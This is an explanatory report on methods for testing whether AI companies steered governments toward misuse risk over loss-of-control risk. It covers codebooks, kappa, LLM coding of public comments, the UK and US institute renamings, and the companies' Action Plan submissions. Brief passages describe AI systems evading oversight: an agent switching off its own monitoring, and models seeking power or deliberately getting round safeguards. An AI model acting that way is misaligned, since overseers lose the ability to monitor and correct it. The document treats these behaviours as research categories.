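# Methods for testing whether industry framing shaped government AI risk priorities

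## What is the claim, and what would it take to test it?

A government's AI risk priorities are the dangers that it names first, funds work on, tests for and regulates. The two main candidates for top priority are misuse risk and loss-of-control risk. Misuse risk is harm that people do by using an AI system for attacks, such as making weapons or breaking into networks. Loss-of-control risk is harm that an AI system does by acting against the intentions of its developer or user. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, draws a similar line in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) by asking which actor has bad intent, because defences against a bad human differ greatly from defences against a bad AI system. Some harms fit neither category. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and security, gives the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. Nobody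 misused them and they ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables may have hurried governments into mobilising.

Critics of the AI industry say that developers taught governments to worry more about misuse than about the developers' own systems. Others answer that officials, many of them from security agencies, already held that view. Both sides can cite the UK's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. According to Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025), the institute's original aims covered both AI-made weapons and the loss of human control over a highly capable system. The UK government's press release on the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, cited the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual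 abuse. It also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models.

### The case that developers shaped the priorities

The claim rests on framing, which means presenting a problem so that some causes, culprits and remedies stand out more than others. A single word can frame a problem. In the discussion of the blog post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant mentions that some car insurers write "collision" instead of "accident" because "accident" hints that nobody is to blame.

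For AI, the argument is that developers gain when officials see the danger as malicious users rather than the system itself. The obvious remedies for misuse fall on users, through criminal law, account bans, and police and intelligence work, whereas remedies for a dangerous system fall on the company that built it, through limits on training and release, outside inspection or liability. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, give an example of agenda-setting in which a company treats regulation as a question about its users or suppliers and never about itself. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, make a similar argument about everyday harms. They say this matters because public attention is limited, and report that in climate debates, talk of individual responsibility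 tends to crowd out talk of structural causes. The week the UK renamed its institute, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the safety of the plane.

Company texts give the critics some support. De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 public documents on safety from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *What is Safety?*. They found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users, governments and civil society but were vague about who answers for actual harm. In one of the documents, Google urged governments to be cautious about liability for AI systems. Experts divide responsibility differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who rated the developers of general-purpose models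 as highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly all of 24 risks. They gave governments and regulators similar ratings for most of the risks.

A misuse frame still gives developers some responsibilities, though. A government that fears AI-assisted bioweapons will want companies to build refusals and filters, and Google has written that developers are "at the frontline of defense from bad actors". But developers would avoid duties over how they train, test and use systems that might not obey them. In its strongest form, then, the claim is that developers prefer rules against misuse to rules on the systems themselves, that they described the risks to governments accordingly, and that official priorities followed.

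### The case that officials were there already

Security officials had reason to worry about malicious use without any company's influence, because police forces, defence ministries and intelligence agencies exist to deal with adversaries and tend to see a new technology as something an adversary might pick up. In the UK government release, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", citing an international expert report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He would have had no need to add this if he had simply adopted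 a company's framing. But he put misuse first, gave it far more room, and praised US companies for "taking security risks seriously".

People also hold the misuse view sincerely and for reasons, so an official can arrive at it without being lobbied. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments that speakers make about AI risk, records eight speakers who start from the premise that AI systems are tools with no will of their own. They conclude that harm comes from human decisions and that the danger to civilisation lies in misuse.

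Developers talk a lot about loss of control. In the documents that De and colleagues read, Anthropic mentions models that state a desire for power, and Google describes systems that notice a conflict with human instructions and deliberately get round their safeguards. Apollo Research, which studies such behaviour, reports that loss of control also appears in California's Senate Bill 53, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though the people who have to act on it lack a shared definition. Official priorities followed a misuse frame only in some places, whatever developers wanted.

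Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the opposite accusation in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, arguing that companies gained by promoting talk of human extinction because it made present harms such as discrimination look small and made the companies look like the only ones able to control what they had built. If critics can find a profit for the industry in both a misuse frame and an extinction frame, the profit motive is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, recommends being as sceptical of companies that oppose regulation as of those that ask for it, since an accusation of capture can itself be a lobbying tactic.

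### Influence, agreement and capture

Developer influence is a change in an official position that would not have happened, or would have taken a different form, without a developer's action. Officials and a developer can agree without either having influenced the other, so testing an official text for influence means asking what officials would have written if the company had kept silent.

On this definition, a company has no influence if it lobbies hard for a position that officials were about to take anyway, but it has some if it firms up a view that officials had only half formed, or gets a sentence moved from an annex to the first page. Persuading officials to drop a topic is also influence, but a researcher can detect it only by knowing what the document said before or what other governments wrote.

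Regulatory capture is a stronger charge, that policy serves the regulated industry instead of the public because of the industry's own efforts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts the view of the economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory, that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later definition from the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro, under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated firms favour. Taken literally, that definition would count any lasting agreement between agencies and firms as capture. Wei and colleagues instead require both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about, which excludes policies that arose without such influence even where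 industry benefits.

Their definition still requires a counterfactual, and it also requires someone to judge what the public interest required. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Influence can also be benign. If a developer changes officials' priorities by warning them about a real weakness in its models, few people would call that capture. It makes sense to look for influence before debating whether it amounts to capture.

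### Four rival explanations

When an official document and a company's document rank the risks alike, four explanations compete.

- Developer influence: companies moved officials, through submissions (written comments or position papers), meetings, staff or sheer know-how. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned early that regulators need expertise that private companies often hold, and that rules built on it may lean towards industry.
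- Officials' own preferences: security and defence agencies would have ranked the risks this way without any contact with developers.
- Third parties: academics, think tanks or philanthropic funders moved officials. GovAI, a research institute, sent the US standards agency NIST detailed comments on its draft guidance for "dual-use" models, those with both civilian and dangerous uses, and asked for changes to its approach to risk thresholds.
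- Shared evidence or events: everyone reacted to the same thing. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, notes that after Anthropic's review and release of its Mythos model various proposals converged on stronger channels between government and industry for information about AI threats.

Several of these can be true at once, and they can overlap. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) reports fast progress in dangerous capabilities, but its starting point, a "low" cyber and weapons risk rating for GPT-4o, is OpenAI's own. Evidence that everyone relies on may therefore come from a developer. Companies also fund academics, and an academic who then persuades a ministry has carried developer influence if the funding changed the advice. The case is harder to classify if the company merely paid for views the academic already held.

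Kayser-Bril's best example has the same difficulty. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of an open letter on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. But a non-profit organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had issued the letter, and many academics had signed it too. The UK renaming is also hard to interpret. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* connects it to a series of announcements that AI companies would bring their models into national security work, but those announcements are consistent with either the companies seeking out the security services or the security services seeking out the companies.

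### Breaking the claim into links

The claim is too large to test as a whole, but researchers can check its four parts separately: developers framed risk in a certain way, officials encountered that framing, officials adopted it, and they would not have adopted it without that exposure.

Showing that companies put a framing before officials and that a similar policy followed does not establish that the framing shaped the policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is an example. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites comments that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic submitted beforehand, all of which drew on national security, and the White House then published a plan in a similar spirit. (National security is a broader theme than misuse because it includes rivalry with China, which a company can stress without mentioning malicious users.) But the president's executive order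 of 23 January 2025, which called for the plan, came before the comments, as did Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris that February about hostile foreign adversaries turning AI into a weapon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes the industry as adopting the government's frame, and the companies may have chosen arguments they expected the administration to welcome.

The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 reported that companies were already telling policymakers that the US must avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. If those conversations influenced the people who later wrote the executive order, a study that starts with the comments will miss that earlier influence.

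If any link is missing, the claim fails for that decision. But framing, contact and adoption show only that officials agreed with companies after hearing from them. Researchers can't observe what those officials would have done without that contact, so they have to infer it from what the officials wrote beforehand, from governments that had less contact, or from detailed evidence about one decision. In the last case, a likelihood ratio can express how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another.

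### Where the documents come from

Most of the data come from three procedures. A US request for information (RFI) is an agency's public call for written comments before it settles a policy. Anyone may answer, and the agency need not reply. For the Action Plan, the White House science office and its partners opened the call on 6 February 2025 and closed it on 15 March. *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the archive kept by NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, holds 10,068 responses. Staff removed duplicates, off-topic submissions, and proprietary or sensitive personal material, so researchers cannot use the archive to measure the full size of a letter-writing campaign. An RFI also usually comes before any draft exists. Wei and colleagues explain that in notice and comment, a more formal US procedure, the agency publishes a draft rule, takes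 comments on it and answers them in the final version, so researchers can compare the text from before the comments with the text from after.

The European Commission posts a call for evidence or a questionnaire on its website, then publishes the contributions with a summary. Full public consultations normally stay open for twelve weeks. The Commission asks organisations for their number in the EU's Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare their interests and budgets, so a researcher can often trace who paid for a view. It also runs targeted consultations, which only selected groups may answer.

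Researchers can use public-records requests to seek documents that governments did not publish, such as emails, meeting notes and earlier drafts. In the US, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the UK and the EU have similar laws. The agency may withhold or black out material under exemptions for classified information, trade secrets and internal deliberation, among other things. Answers can take months or years. The US act does not cover Congress.

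These exemptions hide more evidence for some of the rival explanations than for others. Thousands of company submissions are in public archives, whereas a security agency's own early assessment of AI is likely to be secret. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to which the Freedom of Information Act does not apply. Private lobbying is also hard to see, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Still, a researcher who counts only archived documents will tend to find more evidence of what developers wanted than of what officials wanted, whichever mattered more.

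## How can a risk framing be measured in company and government documents?

To compare how companies and governments frame AI risk, a researcher has to measure both sets of documents by the same rules. Social scientists do this with content analysis, in which coders split each document into short passages, give each passage a label from a fixed list, and count the labels. Most of the difficulty is in the choices made before counting, such as which labels to include.

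### Choosing the documents and writing the codebook

The corpus, or set of documents to count, should match the question. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) uses 454 texts that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote, 424 of them web articles. That corpus suits a study of how OpenAI presents itself to the public, but an official may have read none of it. Submissions, testimony and meeting papers better show what a company told governments. The government corpus needs documents from before and after the companies spoke.

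Measures of framing also need to account for length, because a longer submission has room for more of every kind of content. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) accounted for length in its analysis of 2,664 public comments on 40 potential regulations. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. A business comment may therefore frame a problem for officials without offering much research, and a codebook can record the framing and the research separately.

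The codebook is a written list of labels, with a definition of each and a rule for hard cases. It needs at least five labels to cover the dispute over misuse and loss of control.

| Code | Apply it when a passage describes | Rule for a hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People using AI for attacks, fraud or other harm | If a hostile state might steal a model, use this code when the worry is what the thief would do with it |
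| Loss of control | A system acting against the intentions of its developer or user | An agent that switches off its own monitoring belongs here; a program that crashes doesn't |
| Accidents | Faults and errors, with no attacker and no system working against its instructions | A medical tool that misreads a scan belongs here unless the passage is about biased results |
| Social harms | Discrimination, job losses, loss of privacy, unpaid use of creative work | Fraud with faked voices goes under misuse |
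| Foreign competition | A rival country getting ahead in AI | A rival country using AI to break into networks goes under misuse |

Coders also need an "unspecified" label, since many official texts mention "serious risks" without saying what they are. They should separately record who is supposed to act. Two companies can both warn about bioweapons while one asks for compulsory testing of models and the other asks not to be liable for what its customers do. If coders record only the danger, those two submissions will be coded the same way.

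Before the main count, two people normally label a trial batch, discuss their disagreements and tighten the definitions. They then label a new batch separately, ideally without knowing who wrote each passage, because a coder who expects Anthropic to worry about safety will tend to label its passages that way.

### Checking that coders agree

The simplest check is the percentage of passages to which both coders gave the same label, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two coders, corrects for this:

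κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance if each had assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 100 passages and decide whether each is about misuse. The first coder says yes to 50 and the second to 60. They agree that 45 passages are about misuse and 35 are not, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would say yes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the time and no 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the time, so pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which most researchers would call usable but not strong.

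Raw percentage agreement is most misleading for rare labels. Suppose each coder finds loss of control in 6 of the 100 passages, but they pick the same passage only twice. They still agree on 92 passages, because both said no to 90. Chance agreement is about 0.89, so kappa is only about 0.29. Reporting only "92% agreement" would hide the coders' failure to reliably recognise the framing they were counting. If loss of control seldom comes up in company submissions, as seems likely, researchers should report kappa for each code and not one figure for the whole codebook.

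Once risk passages are reliably labelled, a researcher can report each danger's share of those passages in a document, and which danger came first. The two measures can differ even across what one minister said on a single day. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee on 24 February 2025 to explain the AI Security Institute's new name. His letter opened with the same dangers as the press release, all of them forms of misuse. The same day, he also warned Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves. A coder who counted only the opening list would put misuse at 100%, while one who also counted the warning would get a lower share. Coders can also record where benefits appear. The written statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) begins with growth and prosperity and discusses risk afterwards.

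### Coding with a language model

Ten thousand comments are too many for most teams to read, so researchers increasingly use a large language model to apply the codebook. Models are fast and consistent, but their consistent answers can still be wrong. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) tested a model's accuracy on the European Commission's consultation about its planned AI law, which ran in three rounds between February 2020 and April 2021. The study had both a free-text submission and survey answers on the same concerns for 348 participants. A model scored the texts for concern about safety, rights and explainability, and five repeat runs agreed almost perfectly, at above 0.99. Yet the scores correlated only weakly with the survey answers, from 0.03 for safety to 0.18 for rights.

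Business associations expressed more concern about AI risks in their submissions than in their survey answers, while public authorities showed a small gap or the opposite one. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina treat this as evidence of how institutions talk in public, not as proof of strategy. Surveys have their own distortions, and the model scored how prominent a concern was in the text, whereas the survey measured how strongly people held it. The gap is a less serious problem for a study of influence than it may seem, because officials see the submission and not the private opinion. But a count of risk passages measures what a company chose to tell officials, so a researcher can't use it to show what the company believed.

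Preset categories cause a different problem. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on which foods shops that accept food stamps must stock. When each model could name the main argument in its own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments. When the models had to choose from 17 categories that human experts had drawn up, full agreement rose to about 30%, and the share of comments that drew three or four different readings fell from 78% to 12%.

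When checked against comments labelled by a person, the models were right 91% to 93% of the time about whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, but only 41% to 70% of the time about its theme. Najera and colleagues conclude that the categories had suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. They studied one docket with rather repetitive comments and used one person's labels as the standard, so the exact figures may not apply to AI policy. But identifying a framing is much more like identifying a theme than identifying support or opposition, so a model's accuracy on support or opposition is weak evidence that it can identify framings.

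US agencies now use language models to sort public comments, which makes it harder to know what officials saw. An official who reads a model's summary sees the submission as the model grouped it, and the summary may not preserve the company's emphasis.

One safeguard is to require the model to support every label with a word-for-word quotation. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) did this for 4,322 submissions on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, so a reader can check any of the 15,368 labels against the source. The system could also add new topics, and it found concerns, such as censorship by payment companies, that a fixed list would have missed. A sensible procedure for AI risk would combine these precautions. People and the model would label the same sample, the researcher would compute kappa for each code, and someone would read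 the passages on which a second model disagrees.

### What two studies found in the Action Plan comments

The largest body of AI submissions that researchers have coded is the public response to the White House's 2025 call for comments on its AI Action Plan. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to classify all 10,068. The model had to assign each comment two of six "worldviews":

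- accelerationists, who want speed and less regulation;
- responsible AI advocates, who stress fairness, transparency and accountability;
- open AI innovators, who favour openly shared models and data;
- safety advocates, who want to reduce long-term and catastrophic risks;
- public interest AI, which centres on rights and public welfare;
- national security hawks, who treat AI as a strategic asset.

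The paper found that companies agreed on American leadership and light regulation but on little else. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and the venture capital firms leaned accelerationist, while Microsoft, IBM and Intel put more emphasis on trust and documentation. Safety advocacy was largely absent. Anthropic was the notable exception, though the paper also counts Intel as a safety advocate for its proposals on secure hardware. Civil society groups wrote more about rights, redress and accountability.

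To check the classification, the team compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The two models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of institution and about 85% of the time on worldview, but these percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Of the 9,583 comments in the final data, 9,318 were labelled "civil society", 249 "small tech" and 16 "big tech", so two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree about 95% of the time. If both models' labels roughly followed those proportions, 99% agreement corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.8, which is still good but less impressive than the raw percentage. The same calculation for worldview would require each model's totals for the six categories. The team also revised its instructions after the comparison, so the agreement figures appear to describe an earlier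 version of the prompt.

The study is of limited use here because none of its six categories, which Carvão and colleagues took from an earlier paper on AI governance, separates misuse from loss of control. The "safety advocate" category covers catastrophic risk of any origin. The instructions list "containment" as a typical phrase for both safety advocates and national security hawks, and they classify any comment that stresses American leadership in international competition as hawkish, even if it also discusses managing risk. A company that asked for bioweapons testing to stay ahead of China could end up in either group.

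The model found no valid second worldview in 463 other comments, mostly angry ones that treated AI as theft of creative work or called for development to stop. The filter for unserious or vague comments removed 485 more, including one that began "AI has no place in the future of America." The grouping of institutions also makes the comparison with industry less clear, because the model had to classify every trade association as civil society, whichever industry funded it. Carvão and colleagues published their data, and the submissions are public, so anyone could code them again with labels that suit the question.

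*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same consultation without preset categories. The team counted word frequencies and used topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together and the researcher decides what each group is about. Individuals voiced strong concerns about how AI would affect their lives, while other groups wrote more about AI development. The team compared these topics with the Action Plan and concluded that it mostly reflected private-sector concerns about security, policy and development.

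Topic modelling doesn't require researchers to sort comments into predefined categories, but it gives up control over what the topics mean. A topic labelled "security" could include passages about terrorists using a chatbot, Chinese spies stealing a model, or the protection of data centres, which a study of who put misuse first would need to separate. A topic that appears in both a company's comment and the government's plan also doesn't show that the company influenced the plan, because the White House had ordered a plan to sustain "America's AI dominance", as NITRD describes it, before any comment arrived. Testing whether the plan granted particular requests requires comparing individual demands with the plan.

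### Why money and staff may be better evidence

Neither study measures what a government did. Budgets, evaluation programmes and staffing may show priorities better than word counts because they involve trade-offs. An institute that assigns ten researchers to criminal misuse can't also assign them to study deceptive models, whereas a ministry can easily reword a press release. A researcher could record how much an institute spends on each danger, which tests it runs before a model's release, and which specialists it hires.

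Testing and spending records also need interpretation. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network is relevant both to criminals who might use the model and to the risk that it might break in without being asked, so the coder has to look for the test's stated purpose. Laboratory work on pathogens may cost more than software experiments on deception, in which case a larger budget would reflect the price of equipment rather than greater concern. Spending also lags behind decisions, often by a year or more, so it is a poor guide to exactly when priorities changed.

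### The official changes that need explaining

Any theory of influence has to explain specific changes and when they happened. In 2025, the UK and the US renamed their bodies for testing advanced AI within four months of each other, and in both cases the change in remit did not match the change in name.

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, but the announcement did change its scope. The government added a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, to study crime and security threats to British citizens. It also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* describes the old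 "safety" label as somewhat wider, covering misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI models on society.

Misuse gained a team and social harms dropped off the agenda, while loss of control remained at least in Kyle's account of the risks. A codebook with only two labels, misuse and loss of control, would miss the biggest change, which was the removal of social harms. This record fits the claim that misuse pushed out worries about bias better than the critics' claim that it pushed out worries about the developers' own systems. Explaining the UK change therefore requires identifying who wanted bias off the agenda. A list of the institute's later evaluations would show whether work on loss of control continued in practice.

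On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It stayed inside NIST, the standards agency. NIST (2025) described CAISI's new role as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems.

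Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes the renamed center's focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", along with foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Under the codebook above, these risks are mostly misuse and partly foreign competition. The word "demonstrable" could also exclude dangers that testers can't yet show in a laboratory, most obviously loss of control.

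But Lutnick also said that the centre would look for vulnerabilities and threats in systems developed "in the U.S. and abroad", CIO Dive reported, so its work would cover American models too. In the same statement, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie thought in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvão (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". Both were reading the same short statement, and only the centre's later testing and spending could show which was right.

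Before publishing the Action Plan in July 2025, the US had issued an executive order and a call for comments that started from the goal of dominance, and had announced a testing centre with a list of weapons risks. Security was a leading topic in the plan, according to Karakanta and colleagues' analysis. The US government had named foreign competition in official documents months before it named specific kinds of misuse.

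### What each developer stressed

The claim that industry taught governments to fear misuse depends on developers having shared a framing. The Action Plan consultation is a good place to check whether they did, because the companies answered the same question within about five weeks. The table below draws on Carvão and colleagues and on two round-ups of the submissions, one by the law and policy site Just Security and the other Lima-Strong's *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (2025).

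| Company | Main dangers or obstacles | What it wanted for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biological and cyber weapons; theft of models by adversaries | Required tests if evidence shows critical national security risks; the AI Safety Institute kept; tighter export controls |
| OpenAI | China catching up; a patchwork of state laws | A voluntary partnership with government; federal law in place of state laws |
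| Google | A patchwork of state laws; malicious actors learning from forced disclosures | No responsibility for misuse by customers or users |
| Meta | Rivals gaining if the US restricts openly released models | No export controls on such models; federal law in place of state laws |
| Microsoft | Hostile states; lack of public trust | Voluntary frameworks and a well-funded NIST |
| Amazon | Energy shortages; weak cyber defence | Risk-based practices agreed with federal agencies |
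| IBM | Particular high-risk uses; overly strict rules on open models | Separate duties for developers and deployers; voluntary impact assessments, not compulsory audits |
| Intel | Insecure hardware and data | Security built into chips; rules informed by international standards |

In these accounts, the companies' common themes were competition with China, infrastructure and freedom from state laws. No company led with the danger that its own systems might act against people's intentions, and most didn't lead with misuse. None of the three sources counted passages by type of risk, so they show what each company asked for but not how much space it gave to each danger.

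Google comes closest to the pattern that critics describe. Just Security reports that Google argued developers can't answer for every later use of their models, and that businesses deploying the models should be liable for misuse in their own applications. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, went further and urged the government to "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors". IBM took a different approach, asking for controls on risky uses, but reached a similar position. All three shift responsibility away from the model's developer by focusing on use or misuse.

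Anthropic discussed misuse at least as much, and it asked for a requirement that would apply to itself. Its submission proposed that "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems" if evidence showed critical national security risks. Carvão and colleagues label the company a safety advocate, a category they define by long-term risk and AI alignment, meaning work to make systems pursue the goals people intend. Yet the requests they quote concern adversaries, weapons and stolen models. A reader relying on this preset label would assume that Anthropic had pressed the White House on loss of control, while the quoted passages show it pressing on misuse, which is the distinction in dispute.

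The companies framed risk differently outside this consultation, so what a developer stressed depended partly on its audience. Anthropic and Google both discuss loss of control in the public safety documents that De and colleagues read. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina cite Anthropic as a company that emphasizes potentially catastrophic AI risks in its public communication while offering its own safety framework as a model for others. Wei and colleagues' interviews showed that companies were already using the China argument with policymakers by early 2024.

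This could mean that companies tailored their message to an administration that wanted to hear about dominance, or only that they answered the questions they were asked. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by coding one company's submissions to several governments in the same months, and its submissions to Washington before and after January 2025. If Anthropic wrote less about loss of control in its comments to the Trump administration but kept those passages in its public safety documents, it was probably adapting to officials' priorities rather than shaping them.

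Differences between companies' positions are useful because they lead to different predictions about official texts. Under every explanation, a security-minded government would list cyberattacks and biological weapons, so finding that list in an official document is almost no help in choosing between the explanations. Compulsory testing, liability for misuse and controls on openly released models are more informative because developers wanted different things on these issues. If official texts moved towards Google's position on liability in places where Google had access, and towards Anthropic's position on testing where Anthropic did, that would be hard to explain by officials' own preferences alone.

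Researchers can also compare companies' requests about the design of government institutions. OpenAI asked for a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute. Less than three months after the comments closed, NIST called the new centre, CAISI, industry's primary point of contact. Anthropic had wanted the institute kept and given legal authority to test models. A researcher who treated the two companies as one "industry" would count CAISI as a success for both and could not compare how closely it resembled each company's request.

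## What have existing studies of company influence on AI policy shown?

Researchers have mostly studied company influence on AI policy in two ways. Some compare what companies asked for with what governments did, which can show whether companies got their way but not why. Others interview insiders or search news reports for signs of influence, which helps explain how companies approach officials but seldom shows what those officials would have done anyway.

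### Scoring requests against outcomes

Political scientists call the comparison of requests with outcomes preference attainment. It measures how far a decision moved policy towards what an actor wanted:

preference attainment = |status quo − ideal| − |outcome − ideal|

The status quo is the policy before the decision, and the ideal is what the company asked for. The vertical bars mean only the size of each gap counts. A positive score means policy moved closer to the company's position.

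Suppose a government spends 20% of its AI testing budget on misuse, a company asks for 80%, and officials settle on 70%. The gap between the company's request and the government's spending shrinks from 60 points to 10, so the company scores 50. To measure the company's influence, a researcher would have to replace the status quo in the formula with the share officials would have chosen if the company had said nothing. In the invented cases below, the company always wants 80%.

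| Case | Share before | Share officials would have chosen alone | Actual share | Preference attainment | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company persuades officials | 20% | 30% | 70% | 50 | 40 |
| Officials agreed all along | 20% | 70% | 70% | 50 | 0 |
| The company stops a cut | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0 | 20 |

The score is the same whether the company persuaded officials or they already agreed with it, although it changed the decision only in the first case. A company that prevents a cut has had influence but scores zero.

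The same problem affects companies that prefer the status quo. Their ideal equals the status quo, so the first gap is zero and the score can't rise above zero. In the Action Plan consultation, Anthropic asked the US government to keep the AI Safety Institute, which survived under a new name. Even if that request saved the institute from closure, Anthropic's score for it could not exceed zero.

Exaggerated requests distort the score only when policy moves past what the company really wanted. If the company in the example had asked for 95%, both gaps would have grown by 15 points and the score would still be 50.

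Researchers studying capture have struggled for decades to establish what officials would have chosen without industry influence. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, write that scholars have substantial difficulty demonstrating that capture exists, and describe several generations of research that found partial associations or correlations. Tran and colleagues restate Carpenter's argument that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured the agency. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that "the intent and action of the industry itself" turned regulation away from the public interest. A preference attainment score does not measure intent or action. The conclusion to their book, on the Tobin Project's website, says that simple correlations between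 special interests and regulatory outcomes are no longer good enough.

Studies of ordinary US rulemaking, where researchers have far more cases than in AI, give mixed results. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that business comments had disproportionate influence, but later studies with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, did have such influence on final rules. Computational studies of large numbers of comments have found at best weak links between what commenters requested and what the rules contained. One study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. The study attributes this to agencies citing comments, including ones they reject, to build a record that will stand up in court.

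### Did the AI Action Plan follow company requests?

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, four months after it stopped taking comments. Birhane and colleagues quote a coalition of labour, consumer and civil society groups that launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and claimed that Big Tech interests had written the official one. Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student study from Georgetown University, tests a similar claim. It draws on 36 company submissions to federal consultations, but its findings on the Action Plan rest on seven, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, a defence software company.

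Dinesh compares these submissions with five of the Plan's 30 policy goals, and finds that four of them reflect company requests:

- The Plan tells agencies to limit funding for states with burdensome AI rules. Amazon and Google had asked for federal rules to override state ones, and OpenAI wanted state rules on the security of advanced models overridden.
- The Plan supports a science of measuring and evaluating AI models. Amazon and Anthropic had asked for government work on evaluations for national security risks.
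- The Plan encourages openly released models, which Meta had made the first and longest topic of its comment.
- The Plan promises faster permits for data centres, which every company in the group except Palantir had requested.

Export controls on advanced chips are the exception, because the Plan called for stronger enforcement while Google, OpenAI and Meta had argued for different ways of loosening the rules. Dinesh reads this as the limit of industry influence, but Anthropic had asked for tighter controls, so one developer got what it wanted here too.

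Dinesh writes that the similarities "should not be attributed to coincidence" because the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how US agencies make rules, requires agencies to consider relevant comments. That duty applies to notice and comment, the procedure for making binding rules, which is also the subject of the bulletin Dinesh cites. The Action Plan came out of a request for information, with no proposed rule, and the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance specialists, describes the Plan as an advisory document without force of law. So the legal duty doesn't show that anyone in the White House weighed the companies' comments. Officials may well have read them, but showing that would take other evidence, such as emails or notes. Even in rulemaking, an agency can consider a comment and then reject it.

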